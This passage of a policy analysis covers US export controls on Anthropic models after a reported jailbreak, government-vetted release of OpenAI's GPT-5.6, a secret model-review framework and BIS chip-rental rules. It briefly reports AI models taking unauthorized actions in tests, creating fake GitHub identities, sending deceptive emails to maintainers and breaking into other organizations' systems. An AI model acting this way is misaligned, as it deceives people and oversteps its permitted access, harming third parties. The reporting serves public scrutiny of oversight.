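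The government lifted the order after Anthropic added a classifier against the reported technique, as Sacks had promised it would once the company fixed the jailbreak. Officials had reportedly asked in mid-June for guardrails that nobody could bypass, but they settled for less. Many security experts think such guardrails are impossible for any current model. Lutnick's stated reasons for releasing the models did not include the hardening of government systems, which was the condition an official had given on the first night.

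### The earlier fight over military use

The administration and Anthropic had been in open conflict for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that it was using fear of AI to get rules that suited it. The Pentagon then wanted a contract to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

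In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. It had never before applied that designation to an American business. Anthropic sued and, according to the R Street Institute, asked a federal appeals court to suspend the designation. The case was still open when the June order came.

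In a comment that Rozenshtein quotes, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control by linking it to the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out "forever", writing that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Sacks and a White House official both denied any link between the two disputes. Relations had also improved between the disputes. Anthropic coordinated its April release of the first Mythos model with national security agencies, and Axios credits the White House with leading the thaw.

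Anthropic was in an awkward position too, because it had asked for something like this power. Days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment showed that it posed unacceptable risks. Sacks accused the company of abandoning its principles once they cost it money. The charge has some force, since Amazon was an outside assessor and Anthropic rejected the conclusion that officials drew from Amazon's work. But Amodei had also asked for protection "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", which the letter, sent on a Friday afternoon without explanation, did not provide.

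### Four explanations

Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Anthropic suggested that the order might have resulted from a misunderstanding. Officials may also have wanted leverage over future releases, judging by how the government later used the episode.

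Anthropic and the administration mostly disagreed about how much risk to accept, which better communication could not have fixed. There was also confusion. The company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages". But an order based on a misunderstanding should have ended soon after the two sides compared notes, without Anthropic having to change much. Amodei explained on June 12 why he thought the bypass was narrow, and Bessent and Cairncross understood him well enough to disagree. Anthropic's technical staff then spent several days with officials, and by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. A month later Kessler still defended the order.

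If the order was meant as punishment, that would explain why one company got a letter and others did not, why Lutnick set no criteria for lifting it, and why Hegseth was pleased. The R Street Institute calls the order a selective use of export controls "on a disfavored firm". Officials' remarks partly support this reading. One told Axios, "They screwed us", and a source said that a change of attitude might be enough to settle the matter, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

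Other evidence suggests that officials were not trying to hurt Anthropic. The complaint came from one of its largest investors. Officials first sought a voluntary withdrawal, which would have embarrassed the company far less than a worldwide shutdown. They allowed both models back before the end of the month, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If they had wanted to punish the company, they could have left its license application pending for months. Bad relations probably made officials quicker to distrust Amodei's assurances, but don't seem to have been the reason they acted.

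A real security emergency would explain the haste and the NSA's involvement, and the best argument for the order rests on it. Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, then released the same underlying model, with safeguards, to hundreds of millions of people. Within days a friendly company found a way around the safeguards, the NSA confirmed it, and Anthropic would not take the model down. Officials could not know how much further attackers might get, and waiting could have led to a wave of break-ins at banks or hospitals. Taking a three-day-old model offline for a few weeks did little harm by comparison, since customers still had Opus 4.8 and the government could reverse the order at any time.

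The security agencies had their own reasons for alarm. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a commentary on the episode, cites a report published in The Economist on June 11, the day of Jassy's call. According to that report, the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told Senator Mark Warner that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an exercise. The commentary warns against overreacting to the story and quotes a skeptic who pointed out that the agency employs full-time teams to try to break into such systems. Even so, an official who had just heard the story would have taken a report about Fable 5 very seriously.

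This argument justifies pausing Fable 5, but not taking Mythos 5 away from approved American defenders, who were using it to fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. It also doesn't explain why Lutnick didn't mention the jailbreak in his letter, which Anthropic needed to understand before it could fix it.

Officials cared about future models as much as about the two in front of them, as we would expect if they wanted wider oversight. Multiple sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the June 2 executive order. Officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" that order, although it was voluntary. They lifted the controls in return for promises about later releases as well as a better classifier. They had also used the threat before Amazon reported anything, in the quarrel over the telecommunications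 company.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could make the next lab come forward, given that the review was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path set out in the executive order. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also told Congress the restrictions were a step toward objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, concludes that the controls "turned voluntary review into required oversight". The R Street Institute similarly complains that the order amounted to the mandatory clearance the president had disclaimed ten days earlier.

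This doesn't prove that officials planned it that way. Governments often find a use for a crisis they did not want, and Kessler was speaking a month later, to a committee that wanted to know what the order had been for. Anthropic had also submitted Fable 5 for testing before release, so it was an odd company to choose as an example for labs that might refuse. Most likely, the security agencies had already lost trust in Anthropic over the partner list, Amazon's report genuinely alarmed officials, and they then saw what they could gain from the threat. If so, the jailbreak prompted the order but was only part of the reason for it.

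Members of Congress have asked the government for a written explanation. In a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office, the four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. On August 3, five Democratic senators, including Warner, were still asking for the basic criteria. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they asked how the administration will distinguish "isolated jailbreaks" from flaws a company can repair and from abilities that create unacceptable risk. They also asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model and mention export controls as the alternative. The senators requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

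The date of any government assessment of Fable 5 would help settle the matter. Jassy spoke to Bessent on June 11, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic the following afternoon. If CAISI or the NSA had by then written an assessment comparing Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and other models, Kessler's account would hold up well. If the comparison came later, the government restricted the models before working out how dangerous they were.

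## Government review before release and lists of approved users

Ten days before the Commerce Department's first letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their strongest models before release. By the end of June, officials were also helping decide which customers could use a new model, with no published rules for either the reviews or the choice of customers.

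### The executive order of June 2

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The test must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

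Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also choose together which "trusted partners" get the model early.

In the text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", though many summaries describe them as a period before public release. The text sets no limit on how long those partners can have the model before the public does. A May draft had called for models to be provided at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

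The order gives officials access to the model but no say in its release. The model does not have to meet any standard, and the developer may release it after 30 days regardless of what the officials find.

Trump wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Agencies therefore cannot base a license requirement on that section, but they may still use other powers. A later section preserves whatever authority Congress has given them, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the letter to Anthropic ten days later did not violate the order, even though it made a license mandatory. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court.

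The White House said in a social media post that it was not overseeing AI models, because oversight "would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the executive order "voluntary in form".

Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, and in May the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In late June the White House was pressing Meta to join them (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026).

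A developer can legally refuse to submit a model for review, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do. Refusing is risky as long as officials can respond with an export letter. But Anthropic had taken part in testing before it released Fable 5 and still got a letter. Other developers could conclude that submitting a model would not protect them unless they also did what officials asked afterward.

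### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the first to face that choice. By late June it had spent about a month previewing GPT-5.6 for the government, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials about it in early June.

According to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Altman discussed the model on June 24 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The Information reported that Altman told staff the same day that OpenAI would start with a limited preview because the government had asked for one. Two White House offices had made the request, one led by National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the other responsible for science and technology policy. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to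 restrict a model before launch.

On June 26 OpenAI released the three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. Accounts differ on how much say officials had in choosing them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI only notified officials of its choices. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) says that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. That amounts to approval if OpenAI drops any company that officials object to.

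OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to need the government's approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release. It said publicly that such a process should not become the "long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI wanted to work with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

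A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support the comparison. On one exploit-writing benchmark, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April model, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, however, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working one. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

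The limit also covered Luna, the cheapest version. Luna now runs free ChatGPT accounts, so officials either found it safe after two weeks or had included it to avoid deciding which of the three versions to limit.

The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced the general release. It said it was already widening the preview worldwide, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that all three versions became generally available on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch.

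A source described this outcome as a green light from the administration. In a statement added to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The denial about permission is legally correct, but the claim that companies alone decide is hard to reconcile with the two weeks in which officials had a say over individual customers.

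### OpenAI and Anthropic in the same weeks

| Step | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Officials helped test Fable 5's safeguards | About a month of previews and meetings |
| First launch | June 9: Fable 5 to the public, Mythos 5 to selected partners | June 26: about 20 companies |
| Government's step | Export license requirement, three days after launch | Request to limit access, before launch |
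| Penalty for refusing | Civil and criminal penalties | None in law |
| Access during the restriction | Nobody until June 26, then more than 100 US organizations for Mythos 5 | The first partners, with a wider preview from July 7 |
| General release | Fable 5 on July 1; Mythos 5 stayed with approved partners | July 9 |

The government treated OpenAI more mildly than Anthropic, although OpenAI's first list of customers was shorter than the one Anthropic received the same day. Much of the difference came from when the government acted. Anthropic had to take a model away from people who were using it, while OpenAI's customers kept GPT-5.5 and waited two weeks for a better model. OpenAI also didn't have to work out its users' nationalities, because the government was judging a few named companies.

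The request to OpenAI also shows that officials wanted to hold back its strongest model, not only Anthropic's. OpenAI got a request and Anthropic a legal order probably partly because OpenAI agreed, whereas Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. By then, OpenAI also knew that refusing could lead to a legal order.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 delayed a foreign intelligence service's access by at most 13 days, because afterward anyone in a country OpenAI serves could buy access. The delay could still be useful if the extra testing fixed weaknesses in the safeguards or gave defenders time to patch software.

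### How organizations get on a list

Anthropic originally chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, and in the spring the program had about 50. When it wanted to add 70 more, the White House objected, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security, but they also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The government was partly acting as a large customer that did not want to share capacity.

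That was before both the executive order and the export letter. By June the administration was approving the partner list and arguing with Anthropic over later additions. The letter of June 26 made the government's approval of partners part of a legal order.

OpenAI's program for its earlier hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, worked more like an application process. It had several tiers of access, and government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Organizations knew where to apply, but OpenAI still did the vetting and could weigh its commercial interests along with the security risk.

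Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling items such as chips and weights to controlling who may use a capability and for what purpose. He points out that this makes developers gatekeepers who must judge users' intentions and watch for misuse, though their commercial incentives do not always match the public's interests.

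Trump's order gives some idea of whom officials should favor. He told the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Many of the organizations that regained Mythos 5 in June were in the Fortune 500. Starting with large companies makes sense because they run much of the software everyone else depends on. But they also tend to have security teams already, while a small-town hospital may have nobody to use the model even if it gets on the list.

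Anthropic also seems to have prepared to check individual users. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality.

### Access for allied governments and companies

The UK's AI Security Institute had some of the deepest access of any foreign body. It helped test Fable 5 before its launch, and in July it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in these tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there.

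American officials would want to know this about American models, which is a good reason to let an ally test them. But Anthropic reportedly declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's September launch. The report covered only one release, so it does not show that the company had permanently denied the British access to models before release.

The European Union fared worse because the export order cut off its access in June. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Allied banks and utilities were in a similar position because the June 26 list contained only American organizations.

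Companies without access still get some of the benefit. If an American company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in widely used software, the patch protects a bank in Paris as soon as the bank installs it. Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse for distributing such patches. But these patches don't cover software that the bank wrote for itself, which its own staff would have to examine.

The executive order does not mention allied governments or foreign companies, so officials may choose them as trusted partners but do not have to. In August it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The EU declined to comment, and the British government did not respond.

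### The framework nobody outside can read

In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. On August 4 the White House reviewed it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies, and decided not to publish it. Trump's order required secrecy only for the testing of models' hacking abilities. The official acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

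The framework, as reported, does not quite match the order. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though her source said neither term was clearly defined. National security risk is a broader category than the hacking abilities in the order. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several parts of the government review it. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have only limited use of it.

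This last condition could matter more than the review itself. AI companies use their strongest models internally before release, especially for coding and research, so a month of restricted access could delay a developer's next model as well as sales of the current one. The condition would also address a gap, because a model can do harm while only its developer can use it. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during security tests.

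Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open-weight models once they are released. The framework therefore cannot keep anyone from using the strong Chinese models that developers such as Alibaba and Moonshot give away. Joseph Hoefer, an AI policy lobbyist, said in the article that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. One source said it works because companies want to be in the government's "good graces", which China does not care about.

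Some American developers of open models also worry about the exemption. They told Nolan customers might prefer closed products the government had reviewed, even though the review is not meant as a seal of approval. Companies that were not at the August 4 meeting had no way to check what the framework said about them.

The "repeatable process" that OpenAI wanted thus existed by August, but only for companies that officials had briefed. The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they implemented the June order.

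### The autumn releases and the task force

Later releases that summer went more smoothly. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

In the autumn, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Google released Gemini 4, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. No request like the one for GPT-5.6 has become public for these models. OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, a help page that the company has kept updating, lists a product based on GPT-6 Astra under several ChatGPT subscriptions, including a $100 plan, so officials have not restricted the model to a list of approved users, whatever they did before its launch.

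It is hard to tell from a model's launch whether the government reviewed it. A launch on ordinary terms looks the same from outside if the government tested the model and raised no objection, if the model fell below the classified threshold, or if the developer never submitted it. Such a launch is therefore weak evidence that the government has stopped intervening. It may equally mean that companies and officials now settle their differences before anyone announces a release date.

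In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a plan that relies on independent audits and internal controls, with the industry continuing to regulate itself. The commitment covers how developers run their own safety work, so it does not supply the missing rules on who may use a model.

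On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent had taken part in the June calls with Anthropic.

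Trump said the task force would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). A president cannot give a task force licensing powers that Congress has not created. To hold back a model, the task force would have to persuade the developer or ask an agency such as the Commerce Department to act. Its influence on releases will probably be informal, much like that of the two White House offices that made the request to OpenAI.

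### A license system without published rules

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said in Fortune in June that since Mythos the United States had been under an "informal" licensing regime for AI "with no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it a "backdoor licensing regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects the regime to become more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's approach, which Trump abolished on his first day back in office.

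During the weeks when officials were clearing GPT-5.6's customers, a company needed the government's consent to use a product that was legal to sell. It is accurate to call this a license system, though that may be too generous. Applicants for an export license get deadlines, a legal basis for any refusal and an appeal. A company that was not among OpenAI's first 20 customers had none of these protections, and may not have known that officials had considered its name.

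Defenders of the lists can argue that lists are faster and narrower than the alternatives. OpenAI waited 13 days for its general release, far less than the average wait for an export license. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass made a similar point about Anthropic, telling Semafor that the department had kept America secure and in the lead "in just two weeks". A hospital network or power company patching its systems is much better off on a list than under a total ban.

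How good this answer is depends on what officials would have done without the list. A ban on Mythos 5 was already in place, so the list clearly gave some people access they would not have had. There was no ban on GPT-5.6. If officials would otherwise have sent OpenAI an export letter like Anthropic's, the list was the milder measure. If they would have tested the model while OpenAI sold it, the list was itself the restriction. Lutnick talked with Altman two days before the launch, so it is plausible that he threatened a letter, but there is no public evidence that he did.

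There is also a decent reason to keep the NSA's tests secret. If the agency published them, developers could train models to stay just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry it most. But officials could still publish a deadline for their answers, the criteria for trusted partners and a way to appeal without revealing anything about hacking. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who does not oppose regulation, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

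In June, officials could say they had no time to write rules, because a powerful model was about to go on sale and the framework was not due until August. They lost that excuse once they finished the framework. Representative Lori Trahan has cosponsored a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. She says the public could then see and question that oversight.

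## License rules for renting advanced chips from abroad

The White House has not published its framework for reviewing models, but its newest rule on chips is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 132-page *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and restricts foreign data centers that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. A Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips at home can train its own frontier model on rented ones. If the rule works, it could hurt China's AI industry more than losing access to any single American model would.

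### A condition on what the chips are for

Until November, a data center in Malaysia could rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that needed a license to buy them. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows BIS's old advice on cloud computing without abandoning it. BIS controls the shipment of the chips based on what the data center will do with them, and still does not call renting an export.

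Anyone who ships an advanced chip to a foreign data center now needs a license if they know the data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A chip seller therefore has to ask who will use its customers' data centers. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. Under the EAR, a transfer within a foreign country includes a change in an item's end use, even if the item never moves. If a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to Tencent, the operator itself needs an American license. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even to someone who was not a party to the original sale.

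That reasoning is weaker for a data center that was already serving Chinese companies before November 19, because its use of the chips hasn't changed. BIS gave such operators 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An operator that wants to keep buying new chips would take that threat seriously. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable".

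Data centers inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule, because a chip installed in Virginia has not been exported. A Chinese company could still rent that chip remotely unless another restriction applies. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate has not passed, would let BIS control such remote access directly.

### How much a Chinese lab can still rent

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP:

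TPP of a chip = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Computing power counts as "significant" above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. For the faster B200, it is about 330 chips.

If 760 H200s run at 40 percent of their top speed, a typical rate in training, they perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, which needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and more than ten years to train one at the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Without a license, a Chinese lab can therefore still rent enough chips to train a model of late-2024 size, but not enough to compete at today's frontier.

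The lab could try to rent 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as one facility, so the ten sites would have to stay separate. That rules out most large training runs, because their chips constantly exchange results. Separate sites could still run finished models and small experiments. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the industry's comments.

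BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on checks of how customers use them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that a data center must meet reporting and due diligence conditions to use the exemption.

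The rule does not affect someone in Shanghai who asks an American model a question. Answering it uses part of one server for a few seconds, and that server may well be in the United States. The rule's wording covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which could in principle include a Chinese company whose API requests occupied more than 760 H200s at a foreign data center, though few customers are that large. The rule does not settle whether an ordinary prompt is an export, which is the question behind the June order on Anthropic.

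### Five more countries and an exemption for American companies

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add other countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules.

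According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this second requirement, provided that monthly reports are filed. For example, Microsoft can fill a data center in Malaysia with chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not extend to the rental control, so Microsoft would still need a license for chips it meant to rent to Alibaba above the threshold.

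One argument for treating American and foreign cloud companies differently is security, since the US government can inspect and punish an American company much more easily than a foreign one. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in five growing markets, and a rule designed for that purpose would look much the same.

The administration's rule allows data centers in other countries, on easier terms for American companies than for others, but President Trump told reporters on November 20 that "we're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". EconoTimes reports that he also promised "tremendous penalties" but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

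### The chips Washington agreed to sell

BIS says the rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips. On the day it took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that BIS had licensed the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so BIS approved about a quarter.

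AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, BIS allowed it to own almost 200 times the computing power that a foreign data center may rent to Chinese companies without a license. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to the list after BIS had cleared their licenses.

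Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). The small number of deliveries is poor evidence of American restraint, because BIS had already approved the exports and Beijing had been discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia chips.

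*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued in January, set conditions on the sales. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Shipments of a product such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker sells for use in the United States, as Pillsbury explains. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access, so BIS was already worried about rented computing power ten months before the November rule.

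In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain weaker chips sold in China, and in December Trump set the figure for the H200 at 25 percent. ECRA forbids fees for license applications, so the administration collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. These payments give the government a financial reason to approve sales that it has called a security risk, without making the chips any less useful to a foreign military.

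The two policies conflict less than they first appear to. A licensed sale has a known buyer, a cap and a test, whereas BIS had little idea who was renting chips in Malaysia. The H200 is also a generation behind the Blackwell chips that a foreign data center can offer. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that "our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to China. His statement is true if "most advanced" excludes the H200, which can be sold to China under license.

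But BIS justifies the rental rule by citing weapons development and cyber espionage, and a chip that a Chinese company owns at home is at least as useful for both. American officials can ask a data center in Singapore to cut off a customer, but they have no such influence over one in Shenzhen. The decisions better fit an administration that wants to manage how much computing power China gets, and to be paid for some of it, than one that wants to deny it.

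The US government has also used chip-related controls as a bargaining tool. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on listed companies to businesses at least half owned by those companies. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, then agreed on a trade truce, and BIS suspended the extension for a year from November 10, according to the Federal Register (2025). Case-by-case review would make the rental rule easy to use in bargaining too, because BIS could approve more licenses without amending the rule.

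### Megaspeed and the origins of the rule

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is the best-known test of how the government handles suspected diversion. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, and BIS agents inspected the company's site in Singapore with local police. EconoTimes reports that the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The department has not accused Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

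The case became a political problem in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Senior Democrats on two House committees asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, and they requested documents by December 1. Their questions are not evidence of interference, and it is normal to hand a criminal case to the Justice Department.

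In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but officials probably did not write its 132 pages in a week. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported beforehand that officials were finishing it and that it could help the department answer its critics.

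BIS disclosed in its announcement that officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." This suggests that the pressure for the rule came from outside the agency. BIS still has to process the licenses and find violators, so its commitment will now matter more than who drafted the rule.

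### The enforcement record

After BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it took about a year to confirm, on May 31, 2026, that exporters still needed a license to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Nobody has established how many chips exporters shipped in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

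Prosecutors have brought cases against chip smugglers. On December 8, 2025, the Justice Department announced that a Houston businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The same day, Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. The smugglers had still broken the law, since they had no license and had falsified paperwork. But it is hard to persuade a jury, or a customs officer in Singapore, that a chip is too dangerous for China when the president has allowed sales to approved customers there.

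Legal sales also make smuggling harder to detect. When no Chinese company could lawfully own an H200, finding one in a Chinese data center was strong evidence of a crime. Now an investigator has to trace the individual chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the H200 policy creates "ambiguity and enforcement challenges". It also describes cloud access as a "path of least resistance" around the limits on physical exports.

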